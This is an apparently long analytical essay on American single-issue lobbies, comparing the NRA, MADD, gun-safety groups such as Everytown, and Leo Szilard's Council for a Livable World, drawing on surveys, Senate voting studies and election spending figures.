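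The order of events suggests but doesn't prove that the NRA taught gun owners how to talk about themselves. A new gun-control bill could have prompted an editorial and then, a few weeks later, similar letters from people who had never read the editorial. Lacombe accepts that the NRA borrowed some themes from rural life and military service. Lacombe and Howat found that people who had contact with the NRA were more likely to have a strong gun-owner identity. This identity predicted willingness to act against gun regulation, independently of owning a gun. But people who already identified strongly as gun owners may have sought out the NRA.

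### What gun owners do, and what they say they would do

Oliphant and Gramlich reported that in a 2017 Pew Research Center survey, 21% of gun owners and 12% of non-owners had ever contacted a public official about gun policy. The gap in donations was wider, with 28% of gun owners and 10% of non-owners having given money to a group that takes a position on guns.

But non-owners far outnumber owners. If a quarter of adults own a gun, these figures mean that non-owners make up more than 60% of the people who have contacted an official about guns. Some of them presumably oppose gun control, but the survey isn't evidence that officials hear only from gun owners.

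Gun owners and non-owners differ less in single-issue voting than the NRA's reputation suggests. Gallup (2017) found that 30% of gun owners and 20% of non-owners would vote only for a candidate who shared their views on gun control. Views on gun laws are more closely tied to single-issue voting than gun ownership is. In Gallup (2015), 40% of voters who wanted looser gun laws would vote only for a candidate who shared their views, compared with 26% of all voters.

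The gap between the parties has closed, if it ever existed. *Who Thinks Their Freedoms to Buy or Own a Gun Are Restricted* (2024), by the polling organisation PRRI, reports that in 2023, 41% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats said they would vote only for a candidate who agreed with them on guns. None of these surveys shows how many people would desert their party over guns. A Republican whose party always nominates a supporter of gun rights can say he would desert it without ever facing that choice.

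### Senators with an election coming

Legislators' behaviour is a better guide to whom they fear. *The Tyranny of the Single Minded* (Bouton, Conconi and colleagues, 2019) uses the Senate's staggered elections. Senators serve six-year terms, and a third of the seats come up every two years, so on any given vote some senators are about to face the voters while others have years to go. Senators who serve long enough vote on the same issue at different points in their terms, so the paper can also compare each of them with his or her earlier self.

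The four economists expected senators to follow their own views early in a term and to court single-issue voters near the end. The committed minority on guns mostly opposes regulation, so they expected Democrats to move towards gun rights as elections approached. The committed minority on the environment favours regulation, so they expected Republicans to move towards regulation. Abortion has committed minorities of similar strength on both sides, so they expected neither party to move. They tested these predictions on votes chosen by Gun Owners of America, LCV and the National Right to Life Committee.

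| Issue and years | Individual votes studied | Shift in the last two years of a term |
|---|---|---|
| Guns, 1994–2012 | 1,460 | Democrats 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to vote for gun rights |
| Environment, 1971–2012 | 37,277 | Republicans 1.3 to 2.2 points more likely to vote for regulation |
| Abortion, 1997–2012 | 4,995 | No detectable shift in either party |

Senator Tom Harkin, an Iowa Democrat, voted for gun rights only once in these years. He did so in 2008, on the only gun vote held during the last two years of one of his terms.

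The shift on guns is large for an individual senator, at roughly a fifth of the gap between the parties, but it changes few votes in total. If the Senate has 50 Democrats, about 17 will face re-election within two years, and a ten-point shift among them would change fewer than two votes. The 2013 background-check bill fell six votes short. However, the method misses senators who are afraid throughout their terms. A Democrat from a state full of gun owners may vote for gun rights during her whole term, and because her votes never change, she adds nothing to the estimate.

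Neither retiring senators nor those who had won by very large margins showed a detectable shift. That fits the theory, but both groups were small and the estimates are rough. In the simplest comparison, Republicans in safe seats moved 1.6 points towards environmental regulation, while other Republicans moved 2.4. Only the second figure was statistically significant, but the two are not far apart.

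These tests also can't separate the influence of voters from that of donors, because a senator facing an election needs both votes and money, and one who is retiring needs neither. Bouton and colleagues set aside money as an explanation because the sums were so small. Lobbying on gun regulation cost about 2% as much as lobbying on finance or on health. But their totals cover only lobbying and contributions, not independent advertising by super PACs, and a few million dollars can be a serious threat in one race.

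Their last test, which is more useful, found that Democrats shifted on guns only in states with a middling number of subscribers to gun magazines. Senators apparently felt free to ignore subscribers where there were few, and had reason to vote with them all the time where there were many. If senators feared only the lobby's money, the number of gun enthusiasts in their state should matter less, because a lobby can buy advertising in any state. The result favours the view that the power comes from voters, although a sensible lobby would also spend its money where it already had supporters.

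### What money can do without members

A lobby can't move its members to the districts where it needs their votes. If the NRA's four million members of 2010 had been spread evenly across the 435 House districts, each district would have had about 9,200, whether or not its race was close. A donor can spend $5 million on whichever race looks closest that month, and another $5 million on a different race two years later.

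Money can also help bring a challenger into the race. Anyone who runs against an incumbent risks spending months on a campaign that few people will hear about, so a group that promises advertising makes running more attractive. The ads don't have to mention the group's own issue, as UDP showed in 2024, but voters still have to accept the reason the ads give instead.

Money may also matter between elections, by helping donors get meetings with members of Congress. Kalla and Broockman (2016) tested this in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* with CREDO Action, a liberal group that wanted Congress to ban a chemical. In the summer of 2013, CREDO asked 191 representatives from one party to each meet with about a dozen of its local members and hear why they should cosponsor a bill to ban the chemical. A senior aide could take the meeting if the representative was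 busy.

All the people CREDO planned to bring had donated to political campaigns. The researchers grouped similar offices in threes and picked one at random from each group. CREDO told that office it would be meeting "local campaign donors", and told the other two only that they would be meeting "local constituents". The emails were otherwise the same, and did not name the donors or say that they had given to the representative being contacted.

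| Most senior person who agreed to meet | 127 offices told "constituents" | 64 offices told "donors" |
|---|---|---|
| The representative | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| The representative or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Donors were not much more likely to get a meeting, but they met more important people. The second row is based on eight offices out of 64 and three out of 127. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time, though the size of the effect is very uncertain.

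The study measured access to meetings, so it doesn't show whether donors influence votes. Only nine representatives cosponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions from the two groups, and the House never voted on it. Kalla and Broockman also could not tell why the word "donors" worked. Staff may have hoped for contributions or wanted to keep the money from an opponent, but they may also have assumed that people who give to campaigns know or care more about the issue. In that case, the donation worked partly as evidence of how much the donors cared, which single-issue voters also provide.

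### The lobbies compared

Lobbies count their members differently, and some have donors or affiliates rather than a mass membership, so the table describes whatever base of support each lobby has.

| Lobby | Base | Election spending | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Saloon League | Protestant congregations | Over $50 million in one year on all its work, at 2010 prices | A bloc of dry voters moves to the other candidate |
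| NRA | About 5.5 million members, by its own count | Over $50 million in 2016, under $30 million in 2020 | A low grade, which gun owners read before voting |
| LCV | More than 30 state affiliates | $120 million in 2024 | A place on the Dirty Dozen list, with advertising and canvassing |
| Americans for Tax Reform | 234 signers of its pledge in Congress | Rivals can advertise a breach at their own expense | A broken written promise |
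| SBA Pro-Life America | Anti-abortion voters, mostly Republican | $80 million in 2026 | Loss of its endorsement and its canvassers |
| Club for Growth | Conservative donors | About $600,000 against one incumbent in 2008 | A well-funded primary challenger |
| AIPAC | A national network of donors | $84.1 million in 2026, with allied committees | Heavy advertising for a primary opponent |

Spending is a poor guide to how much politicians fear a lobby. LCV spent more than twice as much in 2024 as the NRA did in 2020, yet few Republicans worry about a low LCV score, and the tax pledge costs very little to enforce. But most of these groups rely on more than one resource. Churchgoers, for example, gave the Anti-Saloon League both votes and money.

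Money and committed voters can also increase each other's influence. Suppose a district has 3,000 people who would switch their vote over an issue, but only 30% of them know how their representative voted. She risks losing 900 votes. If a lobby pays to inform 90% of them, she risks losing 2,700, an increase of 1,800. In a district with only 300 such people, the same campaign would add just 180. A lobby with few committed voters gains little by publicising voting records, which may be why UDP campaigned on other subjects.

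### Telling them apart

If a lobby's power comes from voters, it should have less influence where it has few supporters. The pattern in gun-magazine subscriptions fits that. The defeats of Bowman and Bush suggest that the power comes from donors, since UDP did not campaign on its own issue, though both candidates were already vulnerable.

Another way to test this is to see whether a lobby keeps its influence when it has less money. The NRA's election spending and dues fell sharply after 2016, and Republicans in Congress still vote for gun rights almost without exception. That suggests they weren't doing it for the money, but by then many of them agreed with the NRA. Politicians can also fear a lobby's money when it isn't spent. Kalla and Broockman say that counting only the money spent is like concluding that guns hardly matter in robberies because robbers seldom fire them. A fair test therefore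 needs a lobby that has run out of money and politicians who know that it has.

Redistricting might offer a better test, because it can move thousands of gun owners out of a representative's district at once without changing the NRA's budget. If she then votes for gun rights less often, she was probably responding to voters. If her votes change only when the budget does, the money mattered more. Researchers would have to account for the other voters who were moved, because a district that loses its gun owners has usually lost many rural conservatives too.

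## Can victims of a tragedy build a lasting constituency?

The Anti-Saloon League could start with churches and AIPAC with a network of donors. People who have lost relatives in the same kind of tragedy usually don't know one another, and few districts contain enough of them to change an election. But reporters and legislators will listen to them, at least for a while. Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) used that attention to help win two national laws without supporting any candidates. The American movement for stricter gun laws has also relied on victims, but its results have come much more slowly.

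### What the mothers supplied

On 3 May 1980 a car hit and killed 13-year-old Cari Lightner as she walked to a church carnival in Fair Oaks, California. The driver, Clarence Busch, had a record of arrests for intoxication, including one less than a week earlier for another drunken hit-and-run, according to *MADD founder's daughter killed by drunk driver* (2009). Cari's mother, Candy Lightner, set up MADD that September and found other victims through classified advertisements.

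Victims had a moral standing that officials lacked. A legislator could argue about penalties more easily with a road-safety expert than with a mother whose daughter had died. Victims also gave reporters a story. MADD held its first national press conference in Washington that October, and its chapters around the country began holding candlelight vigils. A television film then made the group much better known, according to EBSCO's *Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) begins*.

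MADD's first mission statement, reproduced in its online history, put helping victims and their families before raising public awareness. Bereaved families wanted someone to guide them through the courts, so a chapter could offer them something beyond the cause, much like Olson's selective incentives. Volunteers also sat in on drunk-driving cases and recorded how judges and prosecutors handled them. Their records made local officials' decisions traceable, as a scorecard does for a legislator's votes.

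MADD had 100 chapters by 1982, when President Reagan announced a commission on drunk driving. By about 1985 it had 650,000 members in 47 states, according to *Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD)*.

### Two national limits

Most states had lowered their drinking age to between 18 and 20 by the early 1970s. In 1984 Congress voted to withhold part of the federal highway money from any state with a drinking age below 21. Half the states already had a drinking age of 21 by then. The Senate passed the final bill by voice vote on 26 June, the House accepted it the next day by unanimous consent, and Reagan signed it in July. South Dakota sued, but the Supreme Court upheld the law in 1987, and by 1988 every state had a drinking age of 21.

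EBSCO's *Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD)* also credits MADD with the national blood-alcohol limit of 0.08%, above which the law treats a driver as drunk. Many states had set the limit at 0.10%. In 2000 Congress again threatened to withhold highway money, and within about five years every state had the lower limit.

### How much of the fall in deaths was MADD's doing?

The figures below come from *Epidemiology and Consequences of Drinking and Driving*.

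| | 1982 | 2002 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol-related traffic deaths | 26,172 | 17,419 | −33% |
| Other traffic deaths | 17,773 | 25,396 | +43% |
| Miles driven | 1,595 billion | 2,830 billion | +77% |

If alcohol-related traffic deaths had risen as fast as other traffic deaths, there would have been about 37,400 in 2002, 20,000 more than there were. Safer cars and better roads can't easily explain that difference, because they should have protected sober drivers too. Young people benefited most. Alcohol-related deaths among those aged 15 to 20 fell by 59% between 1982 and 1995, according to *Prevention of Drinking and Driving*.

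New laws explain part of this. *Preventing Impaired Driving Opportunities and Problems* describes an analysis by Dang that attributed 44% of the fall in fatal crashes from 1982 to 2005 to five kinds of alcohol safety law. An ageing population, a growing share of women drivers and a small drop in drinking also contributed. Of the 29 studies on the drinking age counted in *Preventing Impaired Driving*, 20 found significant falls in crashes among people under 21.

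None of this measures MADD's own share. The 44% is too high if some states would have passed the laws anyway, and half the states already had a drinking age of 21 before Congress acted. It is too low if MADD also made drunk driving less socially acceptable, which would have reduced deaths without any new law. *The Effectiveness of Drinking and Driving Policies for Different Alcohol-Related Fatalities* gives MADD the most credit, claiming that no state followed New York's 1910 law against drunk driving until MADD existed. That can't be right, since California police had already arrested Busch for drunk driving before then. MADD probably sped up a change that had already begun.

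### Nobody spoke for drunk drivers

Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) is a charity, so the law forbids it to support or oppose candidates. *Clinical Action against Drunk Driving* notes that American politicians seeking re-election also rarely promise to do anything about drunk driving, partly because opponents can mock them as enemies of alcohol. MADD therefore won without a bloc of voters who would switch sides over drunk driving.

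Mothers Against Drunk Driving could build a constituency because hardly anyone would defend the other side. Drunk drivers had no lobby, and the people who lost most from the 1984 drinking-age law were aged 18 to 20 and voted less than their elders. Restaurants and drinks companies had more to lose from the 0.08% blood-alcohol limit, which might catch a customer who had a few glasses of wine with dinner. Congress passed that limit 16 years after the drinking-age law.

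MADD also survived the departure of its founder, Lightner, who left in 1985 after disagreements with the board. She later complained that the group had become "neo-prohibitionist" when she had meant it to fight drunk driving, not alcohol. The Anti-Saloon League never recovered from losing Wheeler, but MADD still took in almost $37 million in 2023.

### The missing movement for gun control

Shootings have killed many more American children than most of the dangers that parents organise against. The Duke political scientist Kristin Goss began studying gun control after the 1999 massacre at Columbine High School and wondered why such events had produced no mass movement. In *Disarmed* (2006), she accepted that the NRA was formidable but didn't think it was the main reason.

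Goss's own summary, Scholars Strategy Network's *America's Missing Popular Movement for Gun Control*, lists several weaknesses of the gun-control side. Its groups offered nothing like the NRA's membership benefits and had tens of thousands of followers rather than millions. Charitable foundations were wary of the subject, and groups could not use foundation grants to support candidates. The large women's federations had also declined. When Congress first considered gun control in the 1930s, the General Federation of Women's Clubs had two million members and could speak for ordinary people tired of gangsters. Its successors were mostly small professional organisations.

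Modern gun-control groups made things worse by choosing early on to lobby for handgun bans rather than build local chapters. The bans alarmed gun owners, and the groups had no grassroots members to answer them. Gun Culture 2.0 (2015) quotes Brian Anse Patrick, a scholar of the gun-rights movement, who described these groups as "professionally administered vertical bureaucracies" that could stir up public feeling for a while but lacked ties between ordinary supporters.

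Tragedies did produce new groups. Goss studied nearly 50 groups founded in the 1990s and found that 60% were direct responses to a shooting involving young people. On Mother's Day 2000, the Million Mom March brought huge crowds to Washington and to protests in scores of other cities. Its local groups then became chapters of what is now Brady, the oldest national gun-control organisation. Goss found that marchers motivated by concern for children's safety were more likely than others to be active months later.

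Gun-control campaigners also face tougher opposition than MADD did. Drunk-driving laws mostly affect people who have done something dangerous, while background checks and bans on types of rifle affect millions of gun owners who haven't. The NRA spent decades teaching those owners to see such laws as an attack on people like themselves.

### After Sandy Hook

On 14 December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut. The next day Shannon Watts, a mother of five in Indiana, started a Facebook group that became Moms Demand Action. In January 2013 former congresswoman Gabrielle Giffords, whom a gunman had shot in the head in 2011, and her husband founded the group now called Giffords.

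Neither group was ready for the Senate's vote on background checks that April. The bill's two main sponsors, a Democrat and a Republican, both had A grades from the NRA, and most Americans supported the idea. The bill still fell six votes short. The new groups had no record of defeating candidates, so they gave senators little reason to risk angering gun owners.

Michael Bloomberg, the billionaire former mayor of New York, brought Moms Demand Action and a coalition of mayors together in 2014 as Everytown for Gun Safety. According to Hakim and Shorey's *Gun Control Groups Eclipse NRA in Election Spending*, Everytown at first concentrated on state elections and ballot measures. This was sensible because a referendum suits a large group with mild opinions, as LCV had found in California. In 2018, 60% of voters in Washington state approved strict rules on buying semi-automatic rifles and storing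 guns.

That year Everytown and Giffords also outspent the NRA. Hakim and Shorey counted at least $37 million in state and federal spending by the two groups, compared with at least $20 million by the NRA. In *Gun Control Groups Spent $2.4 Million More Than the NRA*, Corbett (2018) relayed a narrower count of just over $11 million in gun-control spending.

Giffords spent nearly $5 million against four House Republicans with A grades from the NRA, and all four lost. Everytown spent $5 million on advertisements in 16 districts without a Democratic incumbent, and its candidates won 15 of them. But Democrats gained about 40 House seats that November, mostly in suburbs like these, and many of the 19 winners would have won without help. The results are therefore better evidence that opposing the NRA was safe than that the groups' spending decided the races. One winner was Lucy McBath of Georgia,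 who had become an Everytown activist after a man shot and killed her teenage son.

### One month instead of four

On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. A month later Congress passed a modest law that tightened background checks on gun buyers under 21. Brady's *Gun Violence Prevention Majorities Win Control of House and Senate* (2026) calls it the first major federal gun-safety law in decades.

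Democrats had 55 Senate seats in 2013, counting allied independents, and the background-check bill got 54 votes. In 2022 they had only 50 seats, but the new law got 65 votes because 15 Republicans supported it. Elections therefore can't explain the difference. The 2022 law was more modest and left out the wider background checks that had failed in 2013. The Republicans who voted for it were also unusually secure. Four were retiring, nine would not face voters for at least two years, and only two were seeking re-election that autumn.

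Speed probably helped too. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle", in which alarm about a problem fades as people realise what solving it would cost, or get bored. But organisations created during the alarm often outlast it. In a simple example, a shooting prompts 100,000 people to become active, and half of those still involved lose interest every two months. The last column shows what happens if local chapters permanently keep 5% of the original number.

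| Time since the shooting | Still active without chapters | Still active with chapters |
|---|---|---|
| One month (Uvalde to the 2022 law) | 70,700 | 72,200 |
| Four months (Sandy Hook to the Senate vote) | 25,000 | 28,800 |
| 23 months (Sandy Hook to the next congressional election) | 35 | 5,000 |

The rate of decline is invented, but any fairly rapid decline gives a similar pattern. Chapters hardly affect a vote held within weeks, but by the next election almost everyone still active belongs to a chapter. A group that has kept its members from earlier tragedies can also start lobbying on the first day, whereas Watts had to begin with a Facebook page.

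MADD could renew itself without rare disasters because alcohol-related crashes killed about 72 people a day in 1982, which gave nearly every chapter new families to help and new trials to watch. Gun deaths are also frequent. March For Our Lives, which survivors of the Parkland school shooting founded in 2018, reports in *We Voted for Our Lives* (2026) that guns were the leading cause of death among Americans aged 1 to 17 in 2024, for the fifth year in a row. But most gun deaths get little national coverage, and public attention rises and falls with massacres.

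### Has the gap in intensity closed?

The Gallup and PRRI surveys suggest that the gap in single-issue voting on guns narrowed between 2015 and 2023, but they don't establish a trend because Gallup divided people by their views on gun laws and PRRI by party.

The Trace (2018), which receives some of its funding from Everytown's charitable arm, reported an exit poll from that year's midterms in which about one voter in ten called guns the most important issue facing the country. The poll shows that guns had become a salient issue, but it doesn't show which side those voters were on or what they would give up for it.

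Gun-safety groups have also copied the NRA's candidate ratings. Everytown and Moms Demand Action award the label "Gun Sense Candidate", and voters can look up who has it in *Your 2026 Gun Sense Candidates* on the Gun Sense Voter website. Unlike the NRA's grades, the label can't distinguish a mild opponent from a committed one, because a candidate either has it or doesn't.

March For Our Lives' *2022 Midterm Scorecards* gave candidates letter grades and covered much more than guns. Candidates had to say whether they would remove police officers from schools, restore the vote to people in prison, ban voter ID laws and end the Senate filibuster. A Republican who supported universal background checks would probably still have received a poor grade.

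### Volunteers as candidates

Everytown has increasingly tried to turn its activists into legislators. *What the 2026 Midterms Mean for Gun Safety* (Kozub, 2026) reports that more than 600 Moms Demand Action volunteers have won office in 42 states since 2021. Matsusaka's findings on legislators suggest that this approach works better than threatening them.

Virginia is the best evidence that victims of a tragedy can build a lasting constituency. In 2025 the state elected a former Moms Demand Action volunteer, Abigail Spanberger, as governor, and all 13 of the group's volunteers who ran for the House of Delegates won, making up a fifth of its Democratic majority. Spanberger then signed a ban on selling assault weapons and 20 other gun-safety bills. But according to Moms Demand Action, only four of the 13 took seats from Republicans, so most of them may have replaced Democrats who would have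 voted the same way.

In 2026 Everytown joined House Democrats' main super PAC in a $10 million campaign for former volunteers running in eight competitive districts. *Gun safety groups jump into midterms with $10 million assist for Democrats* (Solender, 2026) describes the advertisements as broadly about public safety. One for Christina Bohannan in Iowa promised to secure the border, hire police and keep "illegal guns and fentanyl off our streets". Everytown apparently didn't expect to win these seats on gun laws alone, just as AIPAC's super PAC didn't expect to defeat Bowman on Israel alone.

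Democrats won both houses of Congress, and Brady called the result a mandate for stricter gun laws. Knighton (2026), in *No, Midterms Don't Signal Waning Influence for 'Gun Lobby'*, argued that the cost of living had decided the election. Knighton writes for a gun-rights site, but this explanation is more convincing. News From The States' *Following midterm landslide, Democrats pressed by supporters to deliver on promises* (2026) also described voters as wanting lower prices, affordable health care and an end to the war in the Middle East. In Massachusetts, where guns were a separate ballot question, voters kept a 2024 gun law by about two to one.

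The new majority can hold hearings, but most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate and President Trump's signature. His administration has been loosening federal gun rules, with more than 30 proposed changes in April 2026 alone. Like LCV, the gun-safety movement now gains when Democrats govern and loses when they don't. It has more influence in states that Democrats control. In November, Democrats won full control of Pennsylvania, one of five states where Everytown had hoped for that result.

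### Chapters and one large donor

The movement that Goss could not find in 2006 now exists. Brady has more than 90 chapters. Everytown's student wing, Students Demand Action, started its 1,000th group in late 2025, according to Everytown's *Good news and opportunities to take action!*. Student groups must keep replacing members who graduate, however. The Newtown Action Alliance (2026) was still endorsing candidates nearly 14 years after Sandy Hook. Everytown claims more than 11 million supporters, but joining can mean little more than signing up for emails.

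Funding is the main uncertainty. Bloomberg provided about a third of Everytown's budget in 2018 and gave it $22 million for the 2026 midterms, according to Knighton (2026), in *Bloomberg Pumps More Cash Into Everytown As Group Spends Big in Midterms*. His money solved the funding problem Goss had described and kept Everytown going between massacres, when small donors tend to lose interest. But Everytown has never had to continue without him, as MADD had to continue without Lightner after five years.

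## What did scientists gain by funding candidates against nuclear war?

The physicist Leo Szilard wanted to win elections over a catastrophe that had not happened, a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union, whereas MADD and the gun-control groups could point to people who had already died. In 1939 he prepared the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that atomic weapons were possible. He then worked on the Manhattan Project, which built them, and in 1945 he drafted a petition against using them on Japan. In 1962 he founded the Council for a Livable World to fund Senate candidates who wanted arms control. It still endorses candidates, though few politicians have much reason to fear it.

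### Two per cent of income

In October 1961 Szilard told an audience at Brandeis University that the country was in serious trouble. People asked what they could do, and he had no answer. He worked one out in a speech he gave at nine colleges and universities over the next few months. In the printed version, *Are We on the Road to War?* (1962), he said the chances of getting through ten years without war were slim.

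Szilard wanted scientists to visit Washington and speak to officials with "the sweet voice of reason", but he expected politicians to ignore them unless they could deliver votes. So he proposed a movement of single-issue voters. Members would vote in every primary and general election, and in federal races they would consider only war and peace. They would also give 2% of their income to campaigns. Each member would make out a cheque to the candidate but post it to the lobby's office, which would record it and send it on.

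The candidate would then know which cause the money came from. The arrangement also avoided a legal limit. According to a draft history of the Council from about 1968, held in Szilard's papers, neither a person nor an organisation could give one candidate more than $5,000. That limit would have applied to the total if the Council had collected the money and made the gift itself, whereas separate cheques from many supporters could add up to far more.

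Szilard calculated that 20,000 people with an average income of $10,000 would supply $2 million a year if they gave 1% of their income, or $4 million if they gave 2%. *Leo Szilard and the Founding of Council for a Livable World* (Lanouette and Grufman, 2012) describes his plan to spend the money on the Senate as a cost-benefit calculation. The Senate votes on treaties, and every state has two senators regardless of population. A seat in a thinly populated western state was much cheaper to win than one in New York, and it came up for election only every six years. The draft history put the cost of a Senate campaign at $1 million to $2.5 million in general, but about $300,000 in a small state.

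In a memo to colleagues that February, Szilard (1962) reported that the movement had about 400 firm pledges, far short of the 25,000 he wanted. He guessed that finding each supporter would cost $2, which is little to spend on someone who might give $200 a year. The Council's board went ahead with its first meeting in June.

Even 25,000 members would have made a weak voting bloc. If they had lived in proportion to population, fewer than 100 would have been in South Dakota, and many of Szilard's early supporters were scientists at universities such as Harvard, Chicago and Stanford. But supporters in other states could still donate to a South Dakota campaign. By 1963 Szilard had dropped the promise to vote on one issue from his recruiting memo and asked only for money, to be combined with reasoned argument.

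### Twenty thousand dollars in South Dakota

The Council's first endorsement went to George McGovern, who had run President Kennedy's Food for Peace programme and was seeking a Senate seat in South Dakota. Its supporters sent him more than $20,000, worth over $200,000 today. He won by just over 500 votes, according to Realtime1960s' *Election of George McGovern to Senate is Confirmed*, and became the state's first Democratic senator in 26 years.

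If the margin was 520 votes, the Council's $20,000 would have decided the race if it persuaded about 260 people to switch from his opponent, at about $77 each, or brought out 520 supporters who would have stayed at home, at about $38 each. Both seem possible. The $20,000 would have been about 7% of the budget in a $300,000 race, but less than 1% in a $2.5 million race.

But in a race that close, almost anything that helped McGovern could have decided it. He had lost a Senate race in 1960 by 15,000 of 305,000 votes. Realtime1960s' *George McGovern to Run for U.S. Senate in South Dakota* reports a widespread belief that anti-Catholic feeling against Kennedy, who was on the same ballot, had hurt him. In 1962 Kennedy was not on the ballot, and McGovern's Republican opponent, Joe Bottum, had been a senator for only a few months. The Council may have supplied the last few hundred votes, but other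 changes had closed nearly all of the 1960 gap.

The Council also sent over $10,000 to one other Senate candidate and over $4,000 to another, and both won. The three sums total about $34,000, which is what 170 people earning $10,000 each would have given under Szilard's 2% pledge.

By the time of the draft history, the Council had backed 29 Senate candidates, and 22 had won. Only six of the winners were challengers taking a seat for the first time, so most were apparently incumbents, who usually win. In the autumn of 1963, for example, the Council sent $30,000 to senators from North Dakota, Utah and Wyoming so they could start their re-election campaigns early.

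### No pledge required

The Council wanted candidates who saw an urgent need to halt the arms race and preferred diplomacy to force. They also had to be running for a major party, need the money and have a reasonable chance of winning. The Council attached no conditions to its gifts and did not ask for a written promise like Norquist's. It later used questionnaires. In 2007, for example, it put seven questions on national security to the presidential candidates and published their answers.

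Like the Anti-Saloon League, the early Council ignored almost everything else about a politician. Its supporters helped William Fulbright of Arkansas and John Sparkman of Alabama, both of whom had signed the 1956 Southern Manifesto against school desegregation. Three of the seven senators on its list for 1966 were Republicans.

Szilard said the movement must not use its power crudely, because people in Washington wanted to be convinced rather than bribed or blackmailed. A group that supported a senator consistently could expect him to listen as long as it talked sense. But Lanouette and Grufman also report his quip that threatening to withhold donations could work as well as promising them.

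### Missile defence, test bans and treaties

The Council used its access to teach senators about weapons. It began holding private seminars after some Senate aides met its members to discuss missiles, and it kept the seminars small enough for each senator to take part. It brought in a specialist to testify on each bill, while other lobbies sent the same staff to testify on dozens of bills a year. After the Council held a conference on the economics of disarmament in June 1963, a Senate subcommittee held hearings on the subject. The claim that the Council prompted these hearings comes from its own draft history.

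Senators needed this kind of help with missile defence because a defensive weapon sounds harmless. A version of Szilard's memo warned that if the Soviet Union put anti-missile missiles around its cities, the United States would build more missiles to get past them. The Soviet Union would then build more of its own, and the United States would want a defence too.

The Council's candidates could change a Senate decision only if the vote was close. A treaty needs two-thirds of the senators voting, while an ordinary amendment needs a majority.

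| Year | Question before the Senate | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Treaty banning nuclear tests except underground | 80–19 | Passed with 14 votes to spare |
| 1969 | Amendment to stop the Safeguard missile defence system | 50–50 | Failed by one vote |
| 1972 | Treaty limiting missile defences | 88–2 | Passed with 28 votes to spare |
| 1999 | Treaty banning all nuclear tests | 48–51 | Failed by nearly 20 votes |
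| 2010 | New START, limiting American and Russian long-range weapons | 71–26 | Passed with 6 votes to spare |

The 1963 treaty would have passed without the three senators the Council had funded the year before. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, negotiated it after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them both. Years of protest about radioactive fallout had also made testing unpopular. Szilard had called bomb tests a peripheral issue, a symptom of the arms race rather than its cause.

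The Council's best claim to influence is on missile defence. Several senators it had supported were among Safeguard's leading opponents. They lost the 1969 vote, but it would probably not have been close without them. Three years later President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, agreed to limit missile defences. Nixon may have been more willing to give up a programme that the Senate had almost stopped. But Safeguard's supporters could argue that the Soviet Union negotiated only because the Senate had let the programme continue.

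The Council for a Livable World also claims some credit for the American moratorium on nuclear testing and for New START. Mark Hatfield, an Oregon Republican on its 1966 list, co-sponsored the 1992 law that halted American tests, which suggests that helping a sympathetic candidate can bring results decades later. By then the Soviet Union no longer existed and Moscow had suspended its own tests, which made the law much easier to pass. Thirteen Republicans voted for New START, and most of the Democrats the Council had helped would surely have supported President Obama, a fellow Democrat, on the treaty without its money.

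### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 the arms researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. People could understand this "freeze" without knowing anything about missiles, and it did not require the United States to disarm alone. Support grew enormously because President Reagan was building up the military and his officials talked loosely about fighting a nuclear war. About a million people marched in New York in June 1982. That autumn the freeze was on the ballot in ten states and won in nine. Polls found that about 70% of Americans supported it.

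In May 1983 the House passed a nonbinding freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149. Later that month it approved money for the MX, a new long-range missile. A member could please the freeze's supporters with the first vote and the president with the second. The Senate rejected the freeze that October. In 1984 the Democratic presidential candidate, Walter Mondale, endorsed the freeze and lost 49 states to Reagan.

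As with California's coastal referendum, success with ballot measures did not carry over to candidate elections, and many people who wanted a freeze clearly voted for Reagan. Activists set up an electoral group, Freeze Voter, but it had only one election cycle to persuade people who supported a freeze to change their votes over it.

The campaign faded quickly after that. Reagan had softened his language and returned to negotiations, which made the danger seem less urgent. In 1987 the campaign merged with SANE, an older peace group, and the combined organisation is now called Peace Action. It still has more than 100,000 members but gets far less attention than the freeze did in 1982.

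The freeze movement probably influenced policy more than the Council did in those years, because Reagan had to answer it in public. But the 1987 treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles would hardly have been possible without Mikhail Gorbachev, a Soviet leader who was willing to give up more weapons than the United States did. Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons also helped. Nobody can say precisely how much the protests, Gorbachev and Reagan each contributed.

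### Sixty-four years of endorsements

The Council has more than 60,000 people on its email and postal lists, and membership costs $5 a year. It says it has helped elect more than 400 members of Congress and raised $1.5 million for candidates in the 2020 elections, which is about $25 for each person now on its lists. If those people each earned $60,000 a year and gave 2% of their income, as Szilard wanted, they would give $72 million a year.

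Donors send much of the money straight to campaigns, by cheque or online, so the Council's own PAC is tiny. It raised $49,070 in the 2024 election cycle and spent nothing on independent advertising, according to ProPublica's *Council For A Livable World Candidate Fund*. AIPAC's super PAC spent about 600 times what the Council's PAC raised on Michigan's Senate primary alone.

The Council for a Livable World's *Senate Victories* reports that every Senate candidate the Council endorsed in 2026 won, including Jon Ossoff of Georgia. Democrats did very well that year, so the wins are weak evidence that the Council's help mattered. In 2018, also a good year for Democrats, 14 of the Council's 15 Senate candidates and 25 of its 35 House candidates won.

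The Council has also moved away from the single-issue approach of the 1960s. Its endorsement of Representative Mike Levin of California for 2026 listed his leadership on climate policy before his support for a bill on nuclear first strikes (Council for a Livable World, 2025). Its fundraising page, *Donate to some or all CLW-endorsed candidates*, described the election as a chance for progressives to win both houses. A Republican who favours arms control, as Hatfield did, would have little reason to expect its help.

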